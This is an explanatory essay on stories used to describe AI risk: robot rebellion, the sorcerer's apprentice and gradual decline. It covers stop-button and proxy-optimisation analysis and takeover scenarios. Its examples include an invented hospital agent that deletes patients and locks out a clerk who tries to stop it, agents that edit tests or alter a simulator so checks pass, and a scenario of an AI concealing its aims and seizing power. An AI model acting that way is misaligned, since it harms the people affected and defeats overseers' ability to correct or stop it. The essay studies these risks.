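# Robot rebellion, the Sorcerer's Apprentice and other metaphors for AI risk

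## The stories and what each says about the danger

People often explain the danger of artificial intelligence (AI) through stories, most of them older than the computer. In the best known, machines rebel against the people who built them. In another, a sorcerer's apprentice orders a broom to fetch water and cannot make it stop. A third, usually about a frog in slowly warming water, describes a loss so gradual that nobody objects in time. The stories differ in what causes the harm, how fast it comes and what anyone could do about it, so a writer who picks one takes a position on all three.

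In an invented case, a hospital puts an AI system in charge of its appointment book and tells it to cut the waiting list from 1,700 names to below 500 by Friday. On Thursday night the system removes 1,220 patients who have not answered a text message. A clerk notices and starts to put them back. The system revokes the clerk's access to the booking software and carries on, and by morning the list is down to 480.

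One newspaper reports that the machine revolted against the hospital after months of taking orders, threw out the patients and locked out the one person who tried to stop it. In this account, the fault lies with the machine and with anyone reckless enough to give such a thing power. Readers will want the hospital to switch it off and never install another.

Another newspaper, using the same computer logs, reports that the system obeyed its instruction too literally. The hospital had asked for a short list, and a clerk who put names back was making it longer. Nobody had told the system that the names stood for people who needed a doctor. In this version, the fault lies with the manager who wrote the instruction and with whoever gave a booking program control over staff accounts. The remedy is a better instruction, a trial run and fewer permissions.

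Both reports fit everything in the logs. Knowing what happened inside the system could settle which report is right, but the logs do not record that.

"Rebel" and "servant" are both metaphors. A metaphor describes one thing in terms of another, so that features of the familiar thing carry over to the unfamiliar one. Lakoff and Johnson, in *Metaphors We Live By* (1980), give the example of argument as war. English speakers attack positions, defend claims and win or lose, and while arguing they lose sight of the cooperative side, in which an opponent gives up time to reach an understanding. The fit is also always partial. People "spend" time as if it were money, but nobody can get a wasted hour back. Everyone has enough direct experience of time and arguments to notice where these comparisons fail, but few people have that experience of advanced AI.

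Framing, the wider term, means presenting a subject so that some of its features stand out, through metaphor, word choice or choice of facts. Willamette University's *Selection and Salience (Entman)* reproduces communication scholar Robert Entman's account, in which frames define a problem, diagnose its causes, pass moral judgment and suggest remedies. The two newspapers differ on all four. AURA Lab's *Framing (Framing Theory)*, a short introduction to the idea, adds that audiences understand the same facts differently. Experiments on real audiences are needed to show how far that holds for AI.

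*The Stories We Govern By* (2025) looks at how narratives of AI risk constrain government decisions. It borrows the scholar Sheila Jasanoff's term "sociotechnical imaginaries" for visions of the future that steer agendas, funding and regulation. People who expect artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's) to cause an apocalypse push for technical safety research and worldwide containment. Critics who think the most urgent risks are already here connect those risks to power and inequality.

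The hospital's system is an AI agent, an AI system that takes a series of actions, such as running code or using websites, to complete a task. Both newspapers describe misalignment, a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users want. The term applies whether the mismatch comes from malice, indifference or a badly written order. A wrecked appointment book is far less serious than an existential risk, which is a risk of human extinction or of humanity permanently losing power over its future. Many people who use these stories are thinking of that larger danger, and each story shows a different way it could happen.

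### Robots, brooms and frogs

The word "robot" comes from *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, a 1920 play by the Czech writer Karel Čapek about a revolt of forced labourers. It is set on an island where a company manufactures artificial workers. Their name derives from *robota*, the labour that serfs owed their masters, and they are made of flesh, closer to serfs than to machines. When workers in America smash the robots, people arm the robots against the workers. Governments then buy robots as soldiers. Ten years into the story, Radius, a robot with an improved brain, refuses to work and says, "I want to be master over people." By then, robots at Le Havre have already founded an organisation and appealed to robots worldwide. The robots declare humanity their enemy and kill almost everyone. Their manifesto includes orders to spare the factories and return to work.

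While the robots surround the house, the managers argue over whose fault it is. One blames the robots. Another, the builder Alquist, blames everyone present, saying they destroyed mankind for profit and progress. The scientist Gall confesses that he secretly altered the robots' "irritability", and Helena, the director's wife, says he did it because she asked him to, hoping that more human robots would hate people less. The accountant points out that Gall altered only a few hundred, about one in a million, and blames the number of robots instead. The popular version omits much of this, and the machines simply rebel. Čapek complained early on about how critics read the play, and Seton Hill University's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* quotes his reply, "I was much more interested in men than in Robots."

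The popular version today owes more to *The Terminator*, the 1984 film in which Skynet, a military computer network, tries to exterminate humanity. AISafety.info, an introductory website on AI safety, reports that many people in the field dislike the comparison because the public sees Skynet as malicious, when it could equally be amoral. Defenders of the comparison reply that Skynet attacks people because they threaten its goals and try to disable it, which doesn't require hatred.

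The story of the sorcerer's apprentice goes back to around AD 150, when the satirist Lucian told of a man who overheard an Egyptian priest's spell and used it to make a pestle carry water. Goethe's *Der Zauberlehrling* (1797) made the tale famous. While the old sorcerer is out, the apprentice orders a broom to fetch water for a bath. It keeps going until every basin overflows, and only then does the apprentice realize he has forgotten the word that would stop it. He splits the broom with a hatchet, but both halves get up and go on fetching water. The flood grows until the sorcerer comes home and stops them with a few words. Disney's *Fantasia* (1940) cast Mickey Mouse as the apprentice and multiplied the brooms into an army.

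In the middle of the poem the apprentice, like the first newspaper, starts to describe an accident as a revolt. He calls the broom a "spiteful brute" and a "creature from hell", in Richard Stokes's translation, and its face and its look frighten him. It has a face because he ordered it to grow a head a few verses earlier.

AISafety.info groups the broom with King Midas, literal-minded genies and some of the golems of Jewish legend, as tales of people who get what they asked for and fail to foresee the consequences. Asked for a metaphor for AI, a member of the public who took part in *From tools to thieves* (2025) offered a similar story, the genie in Aladdin's bottle. Midas wishes that everything he touches would turn to gold, and the wish itself is a mistake because it includes his food. The apprentice's wish for a bath is reasonable, but he doesn't tell the broom when to stop fetching water.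 In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw" (1902), a couple wish for £200 and receive it as compensation after machinery kills their son. This story involves malice, because the spell on the paw is meant to punish people who meddle with fate.

No play or film of the same standing depicts slow decline, so people use the story of the boiling frog. A frog dropped into boiling water will supposedly leap out, but a frog in water that is warmed gradually will stay there until it dies. Real frogs usually leave as the water warms. The physiologist Friedrich Goltz reported in 1869 that an intact frog tried to escape at 25 °C and that only a frog without a brain stayed put, although experimenters in the 1870s killed intact frogs by heating them over two hours or more. People still use the saying because it fits any slow change. A columnist used it in 1960 to argue against a thaw in the Cold War, and others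 have since applied it to climate change and civil liberties.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari describes a version of slow decline specific to AI. Harari told Gardels in *Hollywood Miscasts AI As The Terminator* (2024) that the picture of a robot rebellion is "completely misleading". Harari instead described "AI bureaucrats", countless systems inside hospitals, schools and armies that come to make the decisions there. A skilled tax lawyer would be helpless on the savannah, Harari said, but is more powerful than any lion inside the American legal system, and AI is gaining that kind of power. Harari's case rested partly on AI systems being "idiots" outside one narrow field. That is no longer true of the leading models, but the argument that AI can gain power inside existing institutions doesn't depend on it.

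| Story | What causes the harm | Does the machine need a will of its own? | How fast harm comes | Who is to blame | What would prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebellion | Machines resent their service or want power | Yes | Suddenly, once the revolt begins | The machines, and the makers who exploited them or made them too capable | Not building them, or keeping them weak, divided or content |
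| Apprentice | An order has no limit, and nobody can call it off | No | Fast, and in plain view | The person who gave the order without knowing how to end it | Limits in the order, a stop command that works, an expert within reach |
| Slow decline | Many small steps add up, each of them tolerable | No | Over years or decades | Nobody in particular, or everyone who went along | Measuring the change and agreeing beforehand where to stop |

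### What the plots bring along

AISafety.info advises readers to treat such tales as illustrations, not arguments. That is sound advice but hard to follow, because each plot also depends on certain starting assumptions.

A rebellion needs a grievance or a wish for power. Čapek supplied both and explained that they arose because somebody had altered the robots. Most retellings skip the explanation, so anyone who doubts that software can resent its work, or want anything at all, can dismiss the revolt and the danger with it. Harari made a related complaint to Gardels, that people who grew up with *The Terminator* see nothing like it around them and conclude that all is well. Reading Skynet as amoral partly answers such doubts about motive. A system with almost any goal has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, since it cannot achieve the goal once it is off. The hospital's machine,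 for example, locked out the clerk without holding any grudge.

The plot also assumes that people would recognise the rebel's motives, because they are human motives. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks down speakers' arguments about AI risk into chains of cause and effect, found four chains that followed the Skynet or Frankenstein pattern and five with nearly the opposite premise. In those five, a superintelligent system need not be conscious or resemble a human mind, and people come to harm because they fail to recognise or predict what it is doing. The counts are too small to show which view is more common, but the five chains show that a person can expect catastrophe from AI without expecting it to rebel from human motives.

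Many readers will also side with the robots, because their rebellion is a revolt of forced labourers, and *robota* was a living memory for Čapek's first audience. Helena wants the robots to be the equals of people. Kinder treatment is therefore a possible remedy in this story, whereas it would make no sense for the apprentice's broom.

The broom in the apprentice story has no motives, which is why the mathematician Norbert Wiener and later the AI researcher Nate Soares preferred the story when they argued that accidents are more likely than revolt. The story also assumes that the broom understands nothing. But large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots and agents, show a good grasp of what people mean, and AISafety.info notes an ongoing debate over whether that makes literal-minded disasters less likely. The story would not cover an AI agent that understood what its user wanted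 and pursued something else.

Water on the floor is also hard to miss, so the apprentice knows within a few of the broom's trips that something has gone wrong. The hospital might not have learned of its missing patients for weeks if the clerk had gone home early. The apprentice also wants the flood to stop, and nobody in the poem earns money from it. An essay in the *Claremont Review of Books*, which retells *Fantasia* and *R.U.R.* with AI in mind, includes a joke that a sorcerer with as large a financial stake as OpenAI's investors might have let the brooms destroy the world.

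The apprentice's mistake does little damage because the master comes home and stops the brooms. Gardels remarks that humanity has no such magician to put things right once it has handed over control. The ending also supports more than one moral. In Goethe's poem the sorcerer says that only the old master may call up the spirits, which as advice about AI would mean leaving it to qualified people. Harari draws a stricter lesson from the same lines, that nobody should summon powers they cannot control. By that standard, even the sorcerer would have to show that he can control the spirits. The apprentice's one attempt to stop the broom by force deserves more attention than it usually gets, because he splits it with a hatchet and then has two brooms fetching water.

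The story of the boiling frog leaves out whoever lit the stove. For AI this is a serious omission, since companies sell the systems, managers buy them and both gain from each step. The story also puts the whole failure down to perception, since the frog would jump if it noticed the danger. Čapek's *R.U.R.*, the most famous rebellion story, also contains a complete slow decline, but in it people see the danger clearly and carry on. By the time the revolt reaches the island, human births have fallen to zero, and everyone can read it in the newspaper. Universities petition for limits on production, but shareholders refuse and governments want more robots for their armies. When Helena asks why nobody has demanded a halt, Gall answers that people would stone such a man to death, because robots are so convenient.

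### Hostile or accidental, sudden or gradual

Arguments about these stories often confuse whether harm is hostile or accidental with whether it is sudden or gradual. Harm is hostile when the system deliberately works against people, whether out of hatred or because they stand in the way of its goal, and accidental when the harm is a side effect of something else. A sudden takeover is a short, decisive event, while in a gradual loss of control, human influence shrinks step by step until people cannot regain it. Researchers have developed separate theories of how gradual loss of control might happen. When Harari contrasts the robot rebellion with the AI bureaucrats, he changes both things at once, from hostile to thoughtless and from fast to slow. A listener could easily conclude that hostile systems must be fast and accidents slow.

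An AI disaster can be hostile or accidental, and sudden or gradual, in any combination. Skynet's attack is hostile and sudden. An accident could be just as sudden. Suppose two rival states each hand their missile defences to an AI system with orders never to be caught unprepared. One system raises its alert level as a precaution, the other interprets this as preparation for an attack and raises its own, and within an hour the states are in a war that no human or machine was trying to start.

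An accident can also take decades. Courts, tax offices and hospitals pass one kind of decision after another to AI systems, each time because the system does the job better. No system has a goal beyond its task. After thirty years the people who could have run these institutions have retired, nobody has trained replacements, and a government that wants to change course has no way to do it.

None of the three familiar plots covers a danger that is both hostile and gradual. An AI agent might have aims its makers would reject if they knew them. It could do excellent work to win more responsibility, help design its successors, and pass its aims on to them. Over twenty years it might never break a rule that anyone checks, and by the time someone discovered its aims, too much would depend on it for anyone to switch it off. For most of those years, this would look the same from outside as the accidental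 drift of the courts and hospitals.

The remedies therefore differ. A stop command can help against a broom if somebody can reach it in time, but it helps much less against a system that has spent years making itself indispensable. Inspecting an AI system for hidden aims could expose the patient agent, but it would find nothing wrong in the tax office or either missile defence.

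## The argument that accidents are likelier than revolt

The argument that accidents are likelier than revolt starts from the fact that a revolt needs more to go wrong. Both require people to build a machine powerful enough to do great harm. For a revolt, the machine must also acquire a motive for turning on them, while an accident needs only a badly chosen goal or a stop command that comes too late, and people often make mistakes of that kind. Those who make the argument rarely estimate the probability of either outcome.

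### A machine too fast to stop

Norbert Wiener (1960) made an early version of this argument in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. He rejected the common belief that a machine can do only what its makers put into it and therefore always remains open to correction. After 10 to 20 hours of training, programs that learned checkers from records of past games could already beat the people who wrote them.

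Wiener worried first that people might react too slowly to stop a machine. A slow driver hits the wall before reaching the brake, and the sorcerer's apprentice might have drowned while looking up the counter-spell in his master's books. In Wiener's other, slower example, the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum output and goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles, having learned too late that production should have stopped six months earlier. The factory's off switch worked the whole time, but the owner didn't know when to use it. Wiener compared this to ataxia, a condition in which a patient with healthy muscles cannot stand up because no signals arrive about where the limbs are.

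Wiener's second worry was that a machine might be given the wrong goal. He expected armies to use learning machines to decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Such a machine could not learn from real nuclear wars, because enough of them to train it would probably wipe out humanity, so it would have to train on a war game with rules for victory. If those rules differed from what the country actually wanted, the machine might win by the rules and sacrifice the nation. Wiener concluded that anyone who starts a machine they cannot interrupt had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really desire "and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

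Nothing in the bottle factory or the war game involves ill will, but Wiener did not dismiss the rebellion story. He wrote that slave owners wanted slaves to be both intelligent and obedient, and that complete intelligence and complete obedience do not go together. A clever Greek slave, he argued, must often have dominated a duller Roman master. He thought that better machines would bring the machine domination that the Victorian writer Samuel Butler predicted "nearer and nearer". One of his fairy tales also fits the accident argument badly. He lists the genie that the fisherman frees from a bottle among the literal-minded agents of magic, but that genie has vowed to kill the fisherman.

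### A cauldron that is never full enough

In a 2017 talk at Google, Nate Soares, then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety non-profit, recast the broom as a computer program. MIRI published a written version of the talk as *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*. Soares used the Disney version of the story, in which Mickey Mouse wants the broom to fill a cauldron. In his version, Mickey writes a rule that scores outcomes, and the program predicts how each available action would affect the score and picks one with a high expected score.

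| Outcome | Points under the broom's rule | Points Mickey would give |
|---|---|---|
| Cauldron full | 1 | 1 |
| Cauldron empty | 0 | 0 |
| Workshop flooded | not counted | −10 |
| It's funny | not counted | +0.2 |
| Someone dies | not counted | −1,000,000 |

Mickey's own list would go on much longer. The gap between the columns is the first problem, because a flood costs the broom nothing.

The second, less obvious problem is that the program favors adding water even after the cauldron looks full. The broom gets 1 point for a full cauldron and 0 for an empty one, with nothing extra for more buckets, so its expected score is the probability that the cauldron is full. That probability never reaches 1, because there might be a leak or "full" might mean slightly above the brim, so another bucket can always raise it a little.

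Suppose the program is 0.999 confident that the cauldron is full, and one more bucket would raise its confidence to 0.9999. That bucket would add 0.0009 points to its expected score. If the program loses no points for effort, any gain justifies another trip, so the broom fetches the bucket. It then fetches the next one too, even though that might add only 0.00009 points.

A penalty of 0.01 points per trip works perfectly in this example. The broom still makes the early trips, because they raise its confidence by far more than 0.01, but it skips the extra bucket, which would gain only 0.0009.

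A penalty for effort isn't a general cure, because it covers only the actions someone thought to penalize. If it applies to the broom's own trips, the broom can make one trip to set up a second broom and let that one carry the water. Soares described the same loophole for stop commands, where a system could suspend itself as ordered while a helper program it had built went on filling the cauldron. The penalty can also be too small. If a full cauldron is worth 1,000 points, the same small gain in confidence is worth 0.9 points, and a penalty of 0.01 no longer stops the broom from seeking it. Even if a full cauldron is worth only 1 point, the penalty won't stop the broom from barring the door when Mickey is coming with the axe. He would cut the chance of a full cauldron from 0.999 to 0.5, so barring the door saves 0.499 points for a penalty of 0.01.

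Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, an entry in an online reference work on AI safety, lists the unsolved parts of building a safe genie as separate research problems. They include low impact (having few side effects) and mild optimisation (not trying too hard). Penalising an AI for effort is a crude attempt at mild optimisation.

A stop button has a similar problem. Soares first considered a rule that awards a point for being suspended whenever the button is on. The system would then try to cause or prevent a button press, depending on which outcome made scoring easier. Soares next considered adding points so that the system's expected score is the same either way. The system would then have no incentive to tamper with the button, but it would also choose its actions as if nobody will ever press it. It would approve a software update that deleted the button as unused code. Soares knew of no rule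 that kept the button working, removed any incentive to control it and gave the system a reason to protect it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, had imagined a darker version in 2007. *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* describes an "Outcome Pump", a device that resets time until it gets the future its user specified. It has a Regret Button, and any future in which the user presses it gets an enormous penalty. The user asks for help with a parent trapped in a burning building, sees the wish going wrong and reaches for the button. A burning beam falls and kills the user first, and this future avoids the penalty because the button was never pressed.

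### What happens when people push a proxy too hard

Mickey's rule was bad from the start, but people can also go wrong by relying too heavily on a good measure. A proxy is a measurable stand-in for what somebody wants, as test scores are for learning. Proxy optimisation means pursuing a proxy so hard that it stops being a good measure of what it stood for.

Suppose an education ministry tries several reading schemes and adopts the one with the highest test score. Each score is the sum of what the children really learned and an error, such as luck or coaching for the test. Learning and error are independent, and each follows the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Because they vary equally, on average half of any high score is error.

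The scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The best of 10 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.54, so the winning scheme has an expected score of 1.54 × 1.41, or about 2.18. Half of that, 1.09, is real learning. The table gives the same calculation for searches over more schemes. In its last column, one scheme in every thousand also gets 100 undeserved points, perhaps because somebody leaked the test.

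| Schemes compared | Winner's expected score | Winner's true value | Shortfall | True value with rare large errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 1.61 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 0.97 |

With ordinary errors, a wider search still helps. The best of 1,000 schemes teaches more than the best of 10, even though it falls further short of the ministry's expectations, by 2.29 rather than 1.09. Optimizing harder for a proxy does not always make things worse, and some warnings about AI omit this case.

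Rare large errors change the result. Among 10 schemes there is a 1% chance that at least one had a leaked test, but among 1,000 the chance is 63%. A scheme with a leaked test always beats the others, however little it teaches, so the winner's true value rises at first and then falls as the number of schemes grows. The effect is stronger with heavy-tailed errors, where very large errors are rare but much more common than under a bell curve. If learning still follows a bell curve, the winner's true value falls back towards the average as more schemes are compared. Even then, the ministry ends up with an average reading scheme, not a harmful one.

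A proxy can cause real harm when it omits something people value that competes for the same resources as the things it includes. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives the example of a system that recommends posts to users. Its designers value the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, variety and community well-being. Attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four amounts can add up to no more than 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy because the other two are hard to measure.

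Say the system starts with 1 each for revenue and engagement and 7 each for variety and well-being, which uses up the 100 and gives a total of 16. As the system shifts resources towards the proxy, it reaches 5 for each of the four, and the total rises to 20, the highest possible. Anyone judging the system on these early results would call it a success. But the proxy can still go up, so the system continues until revenue and engagement are about 7.1 each and variety and well-being are zero. The proxy has then risen from 2 to 14.1, while the total has fallen to 14.1, below where it started.

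Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a general version. If the omitted features can fall far enough, and a huge gain in one feature cannot make up for the collapse of another, then endlessly optimising any fixed proxy of this kind will push people's welfare below any given level. But the outcome can be good if people revise the proxy at regular intervals, or if the system limits its effect on features that nobody mentioned. The hospital in the invented case could have checked who was leaving its waiting list on Wednesday.

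Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, extend the argument to disasters. They study objectives that score outcomes and ignore how the system reached them. Such objectives are useful because developers can reward a cure for cancer without knowing how to find one. In their example, an AI system maintains an electricity grid's software and is scored on the number of outages and on passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the system loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so the tests still pass. The looser thresholds reduce the number of outages but make a catastrophic blackout more likely.

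In this model, catastrophe comes from competence. A system that acted at random could hardly cause one, since it would struggle to get a single software change accepted. The main theorem is that a safe objective must contain at least *D*/*p* bits of information about human wishes. *D* grows as safe outcomes become rarer, and *p* is the highest chance a capable system has of bringing about any one particular outcome. If *p* is one in a million, the objective needs at least a million times *D* bits. A designer can forbid each bad outcome once somebody has thought of it, but there are too many to list.

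The proof makes the strong assumptions that the objective never changes and that the system maximises it with full knowledge of its surroundings. In the basic version, learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. Marklund and colleagues also consider a version that groups similar outcomes, and argue that the minimum would still be very high. But people and language models generalise much more freely than that. Language models learn about human wishes from an enormous amount of writing, so the theorem is better evidence about a hand-written scoring rule than about a chatbot.

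Marklund and colleagues also point out that most recorded reward hacking, in which an AI system scores well in a way its designers did not intend, has been harmless. They prove that under mild conditions a system with limited capability can do better than no system, even with an imperfect objective. Developers already limit systems in this way when they stop training early or keep a model close to an earlier version of itself, although a weaker system is also less useful.

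### Machines with no drive to dominate

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun made a different objection to the rebellion story in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American in 2019. They argue that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two went together in primate evolution. Intelligence is the ability to pursue goals, but it doesn't determine what those goals are. Female Asian elephants are highly intelligent and live in cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males fight over mates. AI systems never went through natural selection, so they have no survival instinct. Zador and LeCun conclude that robots will stay under human command, and that people should worry more about weapons and lost jobs.

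Soares agreed with much of this. In the 2017 talk, he dismissed the idea that AI will break free of its code or develop a human desire for power. He disagreed about whether a machine without a survival instinct will let people switch it off.

The reply to Zador and LeCun relies on instrumental goals, which are things worth pursuing because they help with almost any aim, such as staying switched on or gaining resources. Soares borrowed an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a robot ordered to fetch milk can take either a safe road or a dangerous one. The robot doesn't need to fear death to choose the safe road, because it can't deliver the milk if a lorry hits it. It also can't deliver the milk if someone switches it off on the way, so even a perfectly obedient robot could resist being stopped.

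This reply is good, but it applies only to a system that chooses actions by their consequences, can predict how being switched off would affect its task, and has some means of preventing the shutdown. A spam filter meets none of these conditions. An AI agent with access to its own settings might meet all three, unless its developers have succeeded in making it accept being switched off. Experiments are needed to find out how often real systems resist. Zador and LeCun are right that intelligence alone does not produce resistance, but they conclude too quickly that only an instinct could.

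A badly designed reward can also turn a means into an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a system that passes through a useful intermediate state on the way to its real goal. Reaching the goal gives a large reward, *M*, but the system then spends a long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. The badly designed reward, or proxy, mistakenly gives a twentieth of *M* for each step in the intermediate state. If a full round takes 100 steps, going for the goal earns about *M*/100 per step, while waiting in the intermediate state earns *M*/20, so a system that maximises the proxy waits there and never reaches the goal. Similarly, a person might save for a house, come to enjoy watching the balance grow and never buy one. If the intermediate state is control over money or computers, the result could look like a hunger for power.

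The argument from evolution also has a gap. Language models learn from human writing, which is full of characters who fear death and resent their masters. A model could pick up such behaviour without natural selection. This makes human-like motives less far-fetched than they seemed in 2017 or 2019, though it doesn't make revolt likely.

### A genie that understands the wish

*Why AI Needs a "Genie Coefficient"* (Schneier and Raghavan, 2026) proposes a measure of the gap between what people ask an AI system to do and what they mean. For example, a friend asked for coffee would pour a cup or buy one, not bring a bag of raw beans or snatch a cup from a stranger. Schneier and Raghavan point out that the major benchmarks measure what AI can do but not this gap. In *Measuring the Tendency of AI Agents to Go Rogue*, Schneier (2026) expects agents to improve, much as they have got better at resisting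 prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the AI reads.

The usual explanation for the gap between what people want and what a machine does is that the machine misunderstands the request. Schneier and Raghavan, in *AIs as Modern Genies*, write that AI has yet to master the unstated context that makes a request sensible. But this doesn't fit well with today's language models, which usually know that someone asking for coffee doesn't want beans. One of Schneier and Raghavan's own examples suggests a different explanation. A coding agent told to make some software pass its tests edits the tests. If asked whether the user wanted that, a leading model would very probably say no, so a better grasp of English would not fix this agent.

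Soares pointed out in a note to the 2017 talk that a system can have a detailed and accurate picture of what people mean and still choose its actions by some other standard. People in the field describe this as "the genie knows, but doesn't care". Similarly, a tax adviser may know exactly what parliament intended by a law and use that knowledge to help clients get around it. On this view, the fault lies in what developers train a system to pursue, and improving the system's understanding could make things worse.

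Critics answer that today's models both understand what the user meant and usually do it, including the parts nobody spelled out. They say people who predicted that this would be hard should change their minds. Defenders reply that doing what people mean may only be a good way to score well for now, and that a more capable system with more options may find better ways.

The critics' argument is stronger for everyday tasks. A model that handles thousands of vague requests sensibly is evidence against the comparison with the apprentice's broom, which follows orders literally. If no such success could count against the theory, it would be impossible to test. The defenders' reply is more convincing for situations unlike anything in training, where good behaviour on ordinary requests is a weaker guide. Experiments that give a model an unusual chance to cheat are more informative than either side's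 general argument.

Training weakens the apprentice story in another way. The apprentice and King Midas stories both put the fault in the order, and Walsh and Osborne (2026), in *AI's 'King Midas' problem*, present the danger as a poorly thought-out prompt. But a model receives prompts only after training, in which developers reward some behaviour and discourage the rest. Nobody writes down the goals that come out of this process. Soares told Nautilus that they may be only loosely related to the rewarded behaviour, and compared this to evolution. Natural selection rewarded people for having descendants, but people ended up caring about love, beauty and good food, and using birth control.

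Soares made this point in 2017, but the broom got more attention. By 2025, when Soares and Yudkowsky published a book on the danger, the emphasis had changed. Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), a podcast interview with Soares, introduces the subject with AI systems that are "grown" rather than "crafted" and "alien drives" that emerge from training. A machine with alien drives differs from both Čapek's robot, whose grievances people can recognise, and the broom, which does what it was told. If Soares is right, careful wording would not have saved the apprentice, because the broom would have had a different goal from the one he gave it.

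*The Two Genie Game* (2026) describes another failure unlike the broom's. One of its two genies learns from the approval of the people who make wishes, roughly as developers train chatbots with human feedback. Because this genie cannot observe whether a wish has really come true, training rewards it for making people believe that it has. The genie is neither literal-minded nor hostile, and the person who made the wish may go away happy. The apprentice did not have this problem, since he could see the water on the floor. The second genie checks for long-term harm and sometimes refuses or changes a wish, so it can seem less useful to the people it serves. The paper presents a mathematical model, not a test of real systems.

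Some accidents may involve no steady goal. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) usually gave models each task at least 30 times and divided their errors into bias, which stays the same across attempts, and variance, which changes. Variance made up a larger share of the errors when models spent longer reasoning or acting. Larger models were more consistent on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones. Hägele and colleagues therefore expect some future failures to resemble industrial accidents more than the determined pursuit of a wrong goal. Such failures would fit poorly with both the robot rebellion metaphor and the Sorcerer's Apprentice, in which the broom keeps doing the same thing.

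Hägele and colleagues used tests with known right answers, however, and saw little sign of badly chosen targets, which most of the argument since Wiener has been about. They worry that where the target is bad, consistent error would come to dominate as models improve. The models they tested, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, are also well behind the best ones of late 2026.

### Whether to disown *The Terminator*

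A news article once quoted Soares making fun of people who illustrate every article about AI with a picture of the Terminator, and printed the quotation next to such a picture. Many people who warn about AI share his irritation with these pictures.

A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, skluug, disagrees. In skluug's view, the case for worrying about AI needs only two steps: people may build AI more powerful than themselves, and it may not share their goals. *The Terminator* contains both. In the second film, Skynet fights back when its operators panic and try to shut it down; it does not act out of hatred. HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, also turns on its crew after they discuss disconnecting it, because it thinks being disconnected would endanger the mission. Critics who remember a hateful machine, skluug suggests, may be thinking of *The Matrix*, in which a machine gives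 a speech calling humanity a plague.

In the forum post, skluug also argues that if AI risk really resembles *The Terminator*, people should admit it even when it is embarrassing. Advocates know that people find the film silly and do not want to sound silly, so they say that the real danger is different, then describe machines that might kill everyone. Listeners will suspect that they have misunderstood or that somebody is hiding something.

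skluug is right about the plot. Skynet resists its operators' attempt to shut it down, which is the stop-button problem with nuclear weapons. A broom that bars the door against Mickey does so for the same reason, and a witness would probably call both rebels. Whether accidents are likelier than revolt therefore depends on what counts as a revolt. The claim is reasonable if revolt requires resentment or a wish for freedom, because a disaster can happen without either. But if revolt means resisting human control, an accident involving a sufficiently capable AI may include one.

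The comparison still misleads in other ways, and skluug concedes some of them. The films involve time travel, which nobody expects. Their war is a fairly even fight, whereas a far more intelligent opponent might leave people no chance, so the danger could be "worse than Terminator". The films also show a single system attacking at once, while some researchers expect many systems and a slower loss of control. And Skynet becomes self-aware just before it attacks, which encourages viewers to watch for self-awareness, though the broom and the milk robot can become a problem without it. Someone who says AI risk is "not like *The Terminator*" could fairly mean any of these things, but should not mean that a machine would let people switch it off.

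## Sudden takeover and gradual loss of control compared

Both a sudden takeover and a gradual loss of control leave AI systems operating outside human control, with no clear way for people to regain it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines loss of control this way and lists both routes to it. The International AI Safety Report, as summarised in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), distinguishes active from passive loss of control. It is active when AI systems evade or oppose human oversight, and passive when people hand over important decisions because they trust the systems or fear falling behind competitors.

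Sudden takeover and gradual loss of control would each take a chain of events, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that every step needs its own evidence. For example, proof that an AI system deceives its testers doesn't show that it could keep a power station running without engineers. Long chains are also less likely than they feel. If each of five steps has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance that all five happen is about 33%.

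### A takeover in five steps

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the best-known version of a sudden takeover in 2014, and Yudkowsky and Soares made a similar case in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The most detailed version is AI 2027, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues about a fictional company called OpenBrain. They present it as one of many possible futures, though they tried to predict accurately.

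| Step | What happens in AI 2027 | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid gain in ability | AI takes over AI research and makes it 4 times as fast, then 25 times, and finally 2,000 times | AI can do the research, and shortages of chips or slow experiments don't hold it back |
| A conflicting goal | The models develop long-term goals that nobody chose | Training misses its target, and human control gets in the way of the resulting goals |
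| Concealment | The AI lies about research that could expose it | The AI knows that people would stop it and can fool their checks or outlast them |
| Wide access | The US government uses the AI throughout the military and in policymaking | People hand over power before they know whether the AI is safe |
| A decisive act | Once it has enough robots, the AI kills everyone with a bioweapon | The first serious attempt succeeds, and the AI can then maintain its own power and chip supply |

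Yudkowsky and Soares don't think a takeover requires as large a first step as the one in the scenario. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they think an AI no cleverer than a moderately gifted human genius could win. It could copy itself almost at once, whereas a human takes 20 years to reach adulthood, and it would think faster and never need a break. In their view, slow progress in AI would delay the danger but not remove it.

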